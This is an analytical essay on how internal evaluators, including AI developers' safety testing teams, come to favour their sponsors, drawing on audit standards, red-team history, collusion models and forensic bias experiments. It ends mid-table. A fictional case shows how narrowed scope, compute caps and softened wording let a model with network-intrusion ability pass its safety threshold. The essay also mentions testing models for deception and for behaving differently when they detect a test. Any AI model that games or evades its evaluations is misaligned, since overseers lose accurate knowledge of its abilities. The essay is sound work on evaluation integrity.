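# Sponsor capture and the independence of internal AI evaluation teams

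## Internal evaluators, their sponsors and what capture means

Internal evaluators are people or teams who test or challenge their own employer's products, plans or controls. Internal auditors check how a company manages its risks and report to the board. Military red teams play the enemy or challenge the assumptions behind a plan. In-house testers at AI developers check new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release.

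An internal evaluation usually has a sponsor, a particular leader or unit that requests it, pays for it, lends it staff or uses the result, and that usually has a stake in the answer. Sponsor capture occurs when an evaluator's choices or conclusions systematically follow the sponsor's interest instead of the evidence. A habit of generous judgement calls in the same direction may be capture, but a single generous call is not.

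*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluation on a spectrum of independence, from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party work by outsiders with no conflict of interest. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI, reserves the label "independent external" for evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, which rules out employees. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *The Three Lines Model*, a guide from the profession's standard-setting body, uses the word in a different sense when it describes internal audit as "fully independent". An employee can have organisational independence, which is structural freedom from control by the people under evaluation. An auditor on the company payroll can have it, provided the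 head of the audited division has no say over the auditor's plan, budget or job.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) defines objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude", so it is a quality of a person, whereas independence is a quality of a position. Either can exist without the other. An auditor who answers only to the board may still go easy on a former teammate, and an engineer whose boss badly wants a pass may still record a fail. Capture can also happen without bad faith, since the Institute warns that people can lose objectivity unintentionally when they review their own work or carry over assumptions from past experience.

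### Capture, incompetence, honest disagreement and fraud

Suppose an evaluation team reports that a model cannot write working malware, and the report is wrong. The team may have lacked the skill to find out. It may have weighed ambiguous results in a way that other competent people would defend. Somebody may have hidden the damaging results. That is fraud, which the Institute's definition limits to intentional acts of deceit or concealment. Or the team may be captured, meaning it leaned towards the answer its sponsor needed, perhaps without noticing.

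A single wrong report seldom shows whether the cause was lack of skill, honest disagreement, capture or fraud. It is more useful to ask what the team would have concluded from the same evidence if the sponsor had wanted the opposite answer. Unskilled testers would have made the same mistake, and an honest dissenter would have held the same view, but a captured team would have changed its conclusion. Someone committing fraud might also have changed the reported result to suit the sponsor, but would have known the true one.

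Incompetence is hard to distinguish from capture in AI testing because its errors tend to favor the sponsor. To measure what a model can do, testers have to draw out its abilities with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. Testers who do this badly will mostly underestimate the model, and a low estimate is usually what someone eager to launch wants. A run of reassuring mistakes is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own. Incompetence can also be a result of capture, since a sponsor who controls staffing can get a lenient evaluation by choosing weak evaluators. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who were involved in red teaming generative AI or closely connected with it. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted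 of four part-time interns. Nothing in the interviews shows that anyone picked those teams in order to lose, but such teams would suit a sponsor who wanted that outcome.

### The Defense Science Board's list of failures

The word "captured" already appears in the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its task force had looked at red teams inside and outside the Department of Defense (DoD). The board's chairman called the department's own record "mixed at best". According to the task force, a red team typically fails because it:

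- does not take its assignment seriously;
- loses its independence, either because the bureaucracy captures it or because the team tries to work out what the sponsor really wants;
- sits too far from the decision and ends up marginal;
- has too little contact with "blue", the owners of the plan or programme under challenge, who come to regard it as one more critic on the sidelines;
- leaks its findings to outsiders and loses the confidence of decision makers.

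The task force added two more for teams that play an adversary: imagining an enemy who thinks as they do, and being too weak, perhaps for lack of resources, to give the blue team an interesting challenge.

Capture by the bureaucracy involves somebody with power acting on the team. The board's example is the war game that the Japanese navy held in May 1942 to test its plans for Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, the reply was vague and nobody followed it up. American carriers did appear on its flank at Midway. The board took the story from a 1955 book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya.

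A team can lose its independence without interference from someone like Ugaki if it guesses what the sponsor wants. The board calls this loss of independence "self inflicted" and says little more about it, but the same passage suggests how it starts. Members of the task force had served on red teams and had rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A team without a clear objective has to infer one, and the easiest evidence to use is what the sponsor evidently hopes for. In the Midway war game, too, many officers left unhappy with the plan, particularly its low estimate of the enemy, but did not speak up.

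Real cases often mix the two. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of testing the boss "subtly hinted" that the defenders should win, because this would save trouble later. The boss applied pressure, but the hint worked only if the team understood what the boss wanted and acted on it. The distinction matters for remedies because a rule that forbids managers to overturn findings would have stopped Ugaki, but it would not stop a tester from deciding, alone and in advance, which findings are worth pursuing.

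Keeping evaluators away from everyone with an interest in their findings can protect them from capture but leave them with little influence. For more than ten years, the US missile defence organisation ran a programme in which small groups of young officers and civilian engineers, working without classified information, invented ways to defeat American missile defences. They completed over a dozen missions and in several cases demonstrated their countermeasures in flight tests. It would be hard to accuse them of working too closely with the missile defence programme, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether their work had much effect on it.

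The board's answer was "independence with accountability". The team should be independent so that it does not become subordinate to the programmes it challenges, and accountable for being relevant and on time and for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of the process. Both belong to what the board called top cover, which consists of a charter and a reporting relationship, backed if necessary by the most senior leaders, and a process that makes leaders consider the findings seriously and in time to act, though they need not accept them. The board also asked for unusually careful selection of staff, close interaction between red and blue teams, and good timing, since the money is already spent when a red team arrives late, and a heavy-handed team that arrives early can kill a promising idea. It thought that a culture which values internal criticism might matter more than these measures,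 and noted that the organisations most in need of red teams often lack such a culture.

These judgements come from experienced people who had seen many teams, including a Navy programme that had tested the security of the Navy's own missile submarines since the early 1970s. They don't come from comparing teams that had each attribute with teams that lacked it. The board wanted plenty of contact between red and blue teams, which makes findings usable, but a tester later told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

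Holding a team accountable requires someone to judge whether its work was relevant and timely, a difficulty the board's phrase leaves out. If that person runs the programme under test, accountability becomes a means of capture. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red teams with older cybersecurity ones, found that AI teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms and recommended that they adopt some to build trust with their hosts. That advice is sound only if the team also answers to someone above the host.

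### The three lines model

Large companies commonly use the three lines model, known as the three lines of defence until it was revised in July 2020, to decide who answers to whom. It describes roles and is not meant as an organisation chart.

People in first-line roles deliver the product or service and are responsible for its risks. Second-line specialists, in fields such as compliance, information security and risk management, help, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent opinion on how well everyone else is managing risk.

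The important boundary is between the second line and the third, internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats second-line specialists as part of management, even when a chief risk officer reports directly to the board. Specialists who only monitor and advise come close to third-line work, but in the Institute's view, once they set limits or write policy they cannot give an independent opinion of that work. Banking supervisors draw the boundary elsewhere. A glossary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists risk management and compliance beside internal audit as functions whose responsibility is independent from management. The same risk team could therefore count as independent under the BIS definition and as part of management under the Institute's. The Institute also cautions that for internal audit itself "independence does not mean isolation", a concern the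 Defense Science Board would have recognised.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, so it is uncertain how much protection it gives. Even so, in a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters said their organisation followed it. Some of the criticisms Schuett collects in effect describe capture. Second-line staff are close to the people who earn the profits and may take on their appetite for risk. They also may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

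The three lines model roughly classifies three common kinds of tester at AI developers. Capability testers measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. Alignment testers examine whether it tends to deceive its users, pursue goals nobody gave it, or behave differently when it detects a test. Security red teams attack the company's systems and the model's safeguards. All three do second-line work when they check what others have built. Many are closer to the first line, because researchers who test a model for deception may also design the training meant to remove it, and then they review their own work. Schuett observed that technical safety teams could take on second-line duties but rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk.

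Almost no such team belongs to the third line, which would require it to answer to the board and own none of the safeguards under review. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could bring in a red team to check whether the first two lines had missed something. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a developer might set up the auditors. Management runs the ordinary capability tests before a launch, which are a different exercise.

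### A fictional team of twelve

In an invented case, an AI developer has an evaluation team of twelve: a lead, five capability testers, three alignment testers and three security red teamers. The lead reports to the head of research. A new model is due to launch in six weeks. The company has published a safety framework that links a model's measured abilities to required safeguards. Under this framework, a model that can break into a defended corporate network without human help may not launch until engineers have added stronger protections, which would take about two months. Three sponsors are waiting for the team's report.

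Suppose the sponsor is a head of product who has promised customers a release date. The sponsor can narrow the scope by asking for tests of the chat version with its filters on and leaving out the coding agent that ships the same day, although the agent is where an ability to attack networks would show. The sponsor can also give the team the finished model only in the last week, when everyone involved knows that a bad result would mean a public delay. Of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed, eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Finally, the sponsor can soften the wording, so that the testers' finding that the model broke into two of ten practice networks becomes "limited success under artificial conditions" in the summary for executives.

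The head of research wants computing power and speed. Processors running evaluations can't be used to train the next model, so the head of research presses evaluators to use faster methods that need less computing power. Suppose the model breaks into a particular network on 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. A cap on computing power may look like an administrative detail, but it can determine whether the team finds the ability at all. The head of research can also offer an earlier version of the model for testing while training continues, so the results will apply to a version that the company won't release.

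The head of the safety framework must certify the model and so needs an answer that fits the form, even though this sponsor would seem to be the team's natural ally. One temptation is to test only what the framework names. A domain expert told Ren and colleagues about checking a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, which finds little beyond the listed words. Another temptation is to report "we could not rule it out" as "we did not find it". But a sponsor who signs the certificate may also fear a missed danger far more than a needless delay. That sponsor may welcome alarming results on thin evidence, and a team that learns to supply such results is captured too.

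The three sponsors want different things. A hundred attempts per network would give the head of the safety framework a result that is easy to defend, but would take computing power from the head of research and time from the head of product. Any concession the lead makes is to a particular sponsor, and one of them, the head of research, is the lead's own manager. Each request also has a respectable reason behind it, since processors are scarce, customers are waiting, and the framework does name those tests. A lead who agrees to all of the requests has falsified nothing, but may still sign a report that places the model below the threshold when it is above it.

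## How evaluators come to favour a sponsor

Capture usually starts when someone with a stake in the answer also controls something the evaluators need, such as their budget, computing time or next promotion. Outside auditors have the same problem. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that companies hire and pay their own auditors and can fire them. An internal evaluator has only one employer and so is more dependent than an accounting firm, which has other clients.

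The Defense Science Board warned that a team might guess what its sponsor wants, and dependence helps to explain why. People tend to shift their judgement towards the known preferences of someone they expect to answer to. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) discusses earlier research in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

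Anticipation then affects the choices in an evaluation that have no single right answer. Testers decide how many attempts to give a model, which tools to supply, and whether a break-in still counts as unaided if a tester restarted a crashed program halfway through. Suppose the model would succeed 20% of the time under the most demanding choices, the company's threshold is 15%, and five choices each reduce the measured rate by a tenth. The team then measures 20% × 0.9⁵, or about 12%, and the model passes. To detect the bias, a reviewer would have to notice that all five choices lowered the rate, since each might be defensible on its own.

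The report's wording can hide this. "The model did not reach the threshold" accurately describes a result of 12%, but an executive who reads only that sentence learns nothing about the five choices.

Staffing makes the pattern last. A sponsor who liked the report asks for the same people next time, and a tester who argued about the five choices gets other work. Evaluators also select themselves. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, but 20% would refuse everyone, and 9% would work for the defence, or the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Those who refused everyone opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those willing to take part.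 Neal did not observe whether the psychologists acted on their answers. If AI testers sort themselves in a similar way, the people most worried about a company's models will decline to join it or will leave, and the remaining team will favour launch before any sponsor influences it. The opposite could also happen, since worry about AI is a common reason to join a safety team.

### When hiding a flaw pays

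A tester who finds a flaw and leaves it out of the report makes a deliberate choice, which a simple rule can describe. A tester who reports the flaw gains *v*, the professional value of having done the job properly, and suffers *c*, the sponsor's retaliation. A tester who hides it runs a risk *q* that somebody discovers the suppression, which would bring a loss *L*. Reporting is therefore worth *v* − *c* and hiding is worth −*qL*, so the tester reports when

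*v* + *qL* > *c*.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. In every row *v* is 3, *L* is 40 and the main sponsor's retaliation is 10.

| Situation | Reasons to report | Retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of discovery | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 | Hidden |
| 20% chance of discovery | 3 + 8 = 11 | 10 | Reported |
| 10% chance, and a rival sponsor rewards the report with 4 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 10 | Reported |
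| 10% chance, and a second sponsor adds retaliation of 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Hidden |

With a single sponsor, the tester reports once the chance of discovery rises above (*c* − *v*)/*L*, or 17.5%. A company that can't raise that chance could protect the tester's job instead. If protection cuts the retaliation from 10 to 6, the tester reports even when the chance of discovery is 10%. The loss from discovery also has to fall on the tester. If a scandal would embarrass the company but the tester would lose only 5, the tester would not report even if discovery were certain, because 3 + 5 is less than 10.

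A tester can avoid this choice by not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish deals to misreport what a supervisor has found from deals made beforehand that the supervisor will stop monitoring. In their model, the head of the organisation can ignore deals not to look if monitoring is likely to yield information cheaply. That condition often fails in AI testing, where finding a rare ability can be expensive. A team that skipped this work has no hidden result for anyone to discover, so *q* is close to zero.

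The rule also assumes that the tester knows there is a flaw. A tester who sincerely reads two successful break-ins as flukes is not deciding whether to hide a flaw, so a heavier penalty for suppression would not change the report. Max Bazerman argued in his testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, that this kind of bias is unconscious and that attempts to deter it are therefore "doomed to failure". Other accounting researchers give conscious calculation a larger role. Nelson (2010), in *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing*, treats auditors as people who weigh incentives.

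The same tester could favour a sponsor through calculation one week and self-deception the next, but the two problems need different remedies. Penalties should work on testers who calculate. If testers deceive themselves, a company has to change whom they depend on, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Back-checks can help in both cases, since a second tester can find an error whatever the first one believed.

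### When rival sponsors protect judgement

Economists have studied deliberate suppression under the name of collusion. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, Tirole (1985) analysed an organisation with a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is, and can hide it but can't forge it. When the proof would cost the agent money, both can gain if the agent does the supervisor a favour and the supervisor claims to have found nothing. To prevent this, the principal has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as any favour the agent would offer in return for silence. Tirole concluded that such collusion can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy.

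In an AI company, the board is the principal, the evaluation team is the supervisor and the head of product is an agent. Here too, the team can hide a problem by writing "We found nothing", because an honest team that found nothing would write the same sentence. An AI company may be worse off than Tirole's organisation, though, because his agent could only offer favours, while a sponsor with authority over the team can also punish it.

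A rival sponsor who wants the flaw exposed can break up the deal by paying for disclosure, as in the third row of the table. It is less clear whether competition between sponsors generally has this effect. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) considered several principals who independently try to influence one agent. They showed that the principals always obtain the agent's action at the lowest total cost, but that the action is efficient only if the principals could have obtained the best possible action at no extra cost by colluding. This condition typically fails when the agent dislikes risk and the principals can't see how hard the agent works. Evaluation is like this, because a sponsor sees the report but not the effort behind it.

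Even an efficient outcome may be the wrong one for safety. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), also by Bernheim and Whinston, each bidder states what it would pay for every action the auctioneer might take. The most plausible equilibria under complete information lead to the action with the greatest total value to the bidders and the auctioneer. Suppose a pass is worth 8 to the head of product and 3 to the head of research, while a fail is worth 6 to the head of the safety framework and 3 to the evaluators, who value their professional standards. A pass has a total value of 11 and a fail 9, so the model passes. If a fail were worth 9 to the head of the safety framework, its total value would be 12 and the model would fail. The danger the model poses affects the result only through what these four parties stand to gain or lose, and the businesses whose networks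 it might break into are not among the bidders.

Rivalry between sponsors stops protecting the evaluators when every sponsor gains from a launch. In the fictional company, even the head of the safety framework may want the certificate finished. None of the three sponsors will then reward bad news, though they may still argue over the evaluation's schedule and computing budget, which an observer could mistake for healthy tension. Adding a sponsor then makes things worse, as in the last row of the table, where the tester would report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 27.5%.

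A company could also split evaluation among several teams. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, compared a single regulator with several who each monitor part of a firm, and assumed that any of them would accept a bribe. When regulators are separated, each has less information and therefore less discretion to abuse. Competition between them makes collusion cheaper to prevent and improves social welfare. The result assumes that regulators make only offers the firm would accept whatever its true characteristics, so it does not cover a regulator who risks refusal by seeking a larger bribe. An AI developer might similarly give cyberattack tests and deception tests to separate teams. But if both teams reported to the head of research, that one person could silence both.

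*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) defends the use of openly partisan investigators. Suppose an organisation can reward investigators only according to the decision it finally takes. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, as does one who does no work. Rewarding an unchanged decision therefore encourages idleness, while rewarding a changed one tempts the investigator to hide the evidence on one side. Two advocates with opposite causes avoid this problem, because each has a reason to look for evidence and to expose what the other leaves out. A developer could apply this by rewarding one group for showing that a model is dangerous and another for showing that it is safe, and having both present their cases to someone who gains from neither answer. This would fail in a company where every leader wants to launch, because nobody would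 argue that the model is dangerous.

### Experts told which side had hired them

Theories of collusion describe people who know what they are hiding. Forensic psychology offers better evidence on unwitting bias, because opposing lawyers often hire experts to score the same offender with the same instrument. In 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, prosecution experts gave clearly higher psychopathy scores than defence experts. But lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. To test whether being hired changes an expert's judgement, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned experts to believe they were working for one side or the other.

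The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two instruments, followed by paid work scoring offender files. 118 people signed up and 108 returned to do the scoring, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. A lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes, claiming to represent the prosecution in half of the meetings and the defence in the other half. According to the team's project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the lawyer also hinted at future paid work. The experts then scored the same files, and only four guessed that they were being deceived.

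One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which the scorer judges traits such as lack of remorse and gives a total between 0 and 40. In the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts usually score the same person within two points of each other. The researchers also compared every possible pair of a prosecution and a defence expert, and in 29% of the pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce that result less than 3% of the time.

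Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Short's 2024 master's thesis, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, reports that the significant PCL-R effects ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, at 0.85 a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of half the time. The other instrument, the Static-99R, mostly adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. Its gaps were smaller, from 0.14 to 0.42, and mostly not statistically significant. Bias apparently had more effect on the PCL-R because it leaves more to the evaluator's judgement.

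Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences. In follow-up surveys, all the experts who answered agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Older clinicians suspected younger ones of it, and people in public service suspected those in private practice.

Murrie and colleagues had no group working for a neutral party, so they could not tell whether one side's experts had shifted or both had. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, included one. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse, and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had asked for their opinion. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the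 allegation, but they did differ in which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1, for evidence that all favoured the defence, to +1, participants working for the defence averaged 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. The group working for the court fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The difference between the defence and the alleged victim's side was only just significant (*p* = 0.047), so the finding needs replicating. If it is replicated, a company that compares only its evaluators' final verdicts will miss some of their bias.

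Earlier laboratory attempts to produce the effect had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert describe one team that induced allegiance with letters from the hiring side, and another that used the same letters and failed. Participants in laboratory studies usually have much less to gain than Murrie's experts, who thought they were doing real work for a client who might hire them again. The strength of the evidence also seems to matter. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which expert witnesses read a police interview with a child. Allegiance was more likely when the interview was not blatantly flawed. For AI testing, this suggests looking hardest at results close to a threshold, where a competent tester could argue for either answer.

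Attempts to correct the bias by changing how people think have mostly shown no clear benefit. Otzipka and Volbert had about half of their participants list the evidence in a table, mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This did not significantly change the ratings or the choice of evidence. In other experiments they review, telling participants to consider information on both sides did not help, nor did giving them alternative scenarios after they had read the file. Short reminded people of an expert witness's duty to be impartial, also without success, but with only 38 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

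### Auditors and private judgement

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found a similar effect among professional auditors. They gave 139 employees of one of the Big Four accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor (*p* = 0.037). Their own valuations also leaned towards the company, but that difference was not statistically significant. Neither age nor years of auditing experience affected the results.

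An eight-point gap is modest, but it appeared even though the auditors only read a line about who had hired them. They met no client and did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

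The auditors might still have known they were being generous. To find out whether people believe their own partisan judgements, the researchers ran another experiment with 112 members of the public. In groups of four, participants played the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. The agents first gave public opinions of the company's value, which both the buyer and the seller saw. Each agent then wrote a private estimate that only the experimenter would read, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. This bonus gave any agent who had knowingly shaded the public figure a reason to be honest in private.

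The private estimates remained biased towards the agent's own side. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed what they had said in public. The researchers suggest this can happen because people adjust their beliefs to fit positions they have already taken, and because arguments they have made for one side come to mind more easily than arguments for the other. An AI tester who helps write a model's launch announcement and then evaluates the model would be susceptible to both effects.

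A $3 reward is small, and a larger one might have produced more careful estimates. Still, the result counts against relying on incentives for accuracy alone to fix capture. It also fits the idea of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), which holds that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

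### From courtrooms and audits to AI testing

None of these experiments involved AI testers, and their effect sizes do not carry over to AI testing, since three points on a psychopathy checklist have no equivalent in break-ins per hundred attempts. The bias may still run in the same direction, because the participants included experienced professionals in two fields with rules requiring impartiality.

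An AI tester could well be more inclined to favour a sponsor than Murrie's forensic experts were. Those experts met the lawyer once, while a tester may have eaten lunch with the sponsor for years and may own shares in the company. But a forensic expert has a single client whose wishes are obvious. A tester may have several sponsors, and may also fear a disaster enough to resist all of them.

Scoring an AI test leaves less room for judgement. A program can check whether a model took control of a practice network, much as the Static-99R counts earlier convictions, and the experts showed less bias on the Static-99R. But Murrie and colleagues chose the files and instruments for their participants, whereas AI testers often choose the tasks, tools and number of attempts themselves. Automatic scoring can't correct for a test that was too weak to reveal anything.

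AI testers may also learn more quickly than forensic experts, who rarely get such correction, that they were wrong. After a public launch, thousands of users may try what the testers tried, and some will succeed where the testers reported failure. This raises the chance that somebody discovers a hidden flaw, and it shows honest testers their mistakes. It helps much less when a company keeps a model for internal use, because then only people who work for the same sponsors could find the error.

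## Reporting lines

Evaluators tend to favour the people who can reward or punish them, so an organisation that wants honest results has to choose those people carefully. It usually divides management of the team between two reporting lines. The functional line leads to whoever decides the team's mandate, plan and budget and appoints or removes its head. The administrative line leads to whoever handles daily management, such as expenses and office support. When the two lines lead to different people, a board can protect its auditors without managing them day to day.

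### From charter to final report

Suppose the evaluation team in the fictional AI company answers functionally to a committee of the board and administratively to the head of research. Before any testing starts, the committee approves a charter that sets out what the team may examine. If the charter covers everything the company ships, the head of product can't exclude the coding agent. The committee also approves the team's plan and budget, including computing power. If the plan calls for a hundred attempts on each practice network, a head of research who thinks ten are enough has to persuade the committee.

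When the tests are over, the committee receives the report as the team wrote it. Executives can add a reply and argue for launching the model despite the result. If the committee agrees, it overrules the team's advice, but nobody outside the team can change the report's finding that the model broke into two of ten practice networks.

A company can also adopt these reporting lines on paper without changing who holds power. Deloitte's *The broken triangle?* describes heads of internal audit who do what the chief financial officer wants, whatever the organisation chart shows, because that officer controls their budget, staffing and audit plan. Deloitte bases this on off-the-record conversations and sells advice to companies with such problems, so its account is poor evidence of how common they are. But the account does suggest checking whose refusal would stop an audit.

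### What the 2024 standards require

Under the 2024 standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the board approves internal audit's charter, plan, budget and resources, and authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit. Board members also meet the chief audit executive without senior management present. The Institute expects at least one such meeting a year and considers quarterly meetings a leading practice.

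At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that internal audit is independent and report anything that may have compromised it. The Institute's examples include managers who press auditors to change findings, restrict their access to records or try to narrow the scope the board approved. A budget cut also counts if it leaves the auditors unable to do their job. When a disagreement with senior management over scope or findings threatens the auditors' work, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so it can decide whether to step in.

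The Institute recommends that the administrative line lead to the chief executive, because auditors need enough standing to challenge other executives. It accepts another senior officer if the company adds suitable safeguards. It also warns about a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury department, which that officer runs. That auditor's independence is in doubt even if the functional line leads to the board.

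The two lines are hard to separate, because a manager on the administrative line may review the chief audit executive's performance, and the board only has to give "input" on that review and on pay. If an organisation has no governing body of the usual kind, the Institute uses "board" to mean whoever is at the top, which can mean the head of the organisation and senior management. An organisation that a founder runs alone could therefore comply by having its auditors report to the founder.

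A board may also refuse one of the conditions. The chief audit executive then has to explain, with examples, how the refusal would affect internal audit, and discuss alternatives. If the board and the chief audit executive agree that the condition is unnecessary, the chief audit executive records the reasons and whatever will compensate for its absence. If they can't agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that internal audit doesn't conform to the standards, and should document the refusal for the outside assessor who reviews internal audit at least every five years. The Institute can't make the board accept the condition, so the auditor may end up with only a written record of the refusal.

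### Four places for the line to end

The lead of the fictional team originally reported to the head of research, who runs the unit that builds the models. This arrangement has advantages, since researchers mention problems early and the testers understand the system. But the team's reports reach senior leadership only through someone whose plans they may upset, and who can shorten them, delay them or ask for more work. The typical failure is that this manager filters the findings, so the team remains useful on small questions but its most important findings don't reach senior leadership.

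A peer executive, such as the chief financial officer or the general counsel, usually has less to lose from a bad test result. Testers who report to one can be blunt about research and product but will be tempted to go easy on whatever that executive runs, as in the treasury example. A peer also needs the goodwill of other executives and may set aside an awkward finding in return for their support on something else.

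The chief executive can overrule any department and act on a finding the same day. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy sent Robert Kennedy and Ted Sorensen into another room to draft an alternative reply to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, then signed their version. This worked because the president wanted an alternative, and the Defense Science Board cited it as an example of successful red teaming. Reporting to the chief executive fails when the chief executive is the sponsor, for instance after promising investors a launch date. The board observed that when a red team examines a whole organisation, the senior leadership is often the problem, and that some executives punish people who bring them bad news.

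A board committee can hear a complaint about the chief executive, but its members aren't involved in the daily work. Boards typically hold formal meetings about once a quarter. The fictional model launches in six weeks, so the dispute could begin and end between two meetings unless the lead can call a committee member directly. Directors may also struggle to judge whether two successful break-ins out of ten are alarming, and will probably ask the executives. If they own shares in the company, they may want the launch as much as anyone.

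### Finance chiefs and audit committees

James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*. The officers thought an in-house audit department would protect them better against fraudulent accounts if it reported solely to the board's audit committee than if it reported to senior management. The survey measured their confidence and doesn't show that a department reporting to the committee would catch more fraud.

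An experiment with auditors themselves points the other way. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. They varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. Auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk directly to the committee than to management, and lowered their assessments in response. The researchers also had auditors break the judgement into parts, a technique borrowed from external auditing, but this did not bring the expected benefits.

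One possible reason is that auditors who take a suspicion over their managers' heads still have to work with those managers afterwards. A committee may also react more strongly than a manager, which makes a false alarm more embarrassing. Moving the functional line to the board removes the old boss's power to retaliate, but it doesn't remove colleagues' resentment and may create a new problem if directors dislike bad news. The experiment used a hypothetical case, so real auditors with a committee they knew and trusted might behave differently.

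Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, varied who had the main influence over internal audit and what kind of weakness the auditors had to judge. The weakness was either in a particular process or in the "tone at the top", the example that senior leaders set. Auditors were less likely to treat a bad tone at the top as a material weakness, the most serious grade. They may have been reluctant to criticise leaders, or may have found a leader's example harder to assess. If they were reluctant, auditors are most lenient towards the people whom reporting to the board is supposed to let them criticise.

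Together, these studies only weakly support the idea that reporting to the audit committee makes auditors more objective. The effect may also depend on auditors' career plans. An auditor who hopes for a job in management has a reason to please managers, even when reporting to the audit committee.

### Five placements for military red teams

Military red teams occupy a wider range of positions. *MEB and MEB Red Teams; Required Conditions and Placement Options* (Rega, 2013) compared four teams that had worked in Iraq or Afghanistan with a scheme that NATO was about to introduce. Rega, a Marine Corps major who had spent three years in red teams, rated each on its independence, its contact with other staff, and how far the organisation had set up processes for using its work.

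| Team | Position | Access to the commander | What it influenced | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing, Iraq, 2004–05 | Directly under the commanding general | Daily briefings | How the command understood its problems, including new enemy tactics | High |
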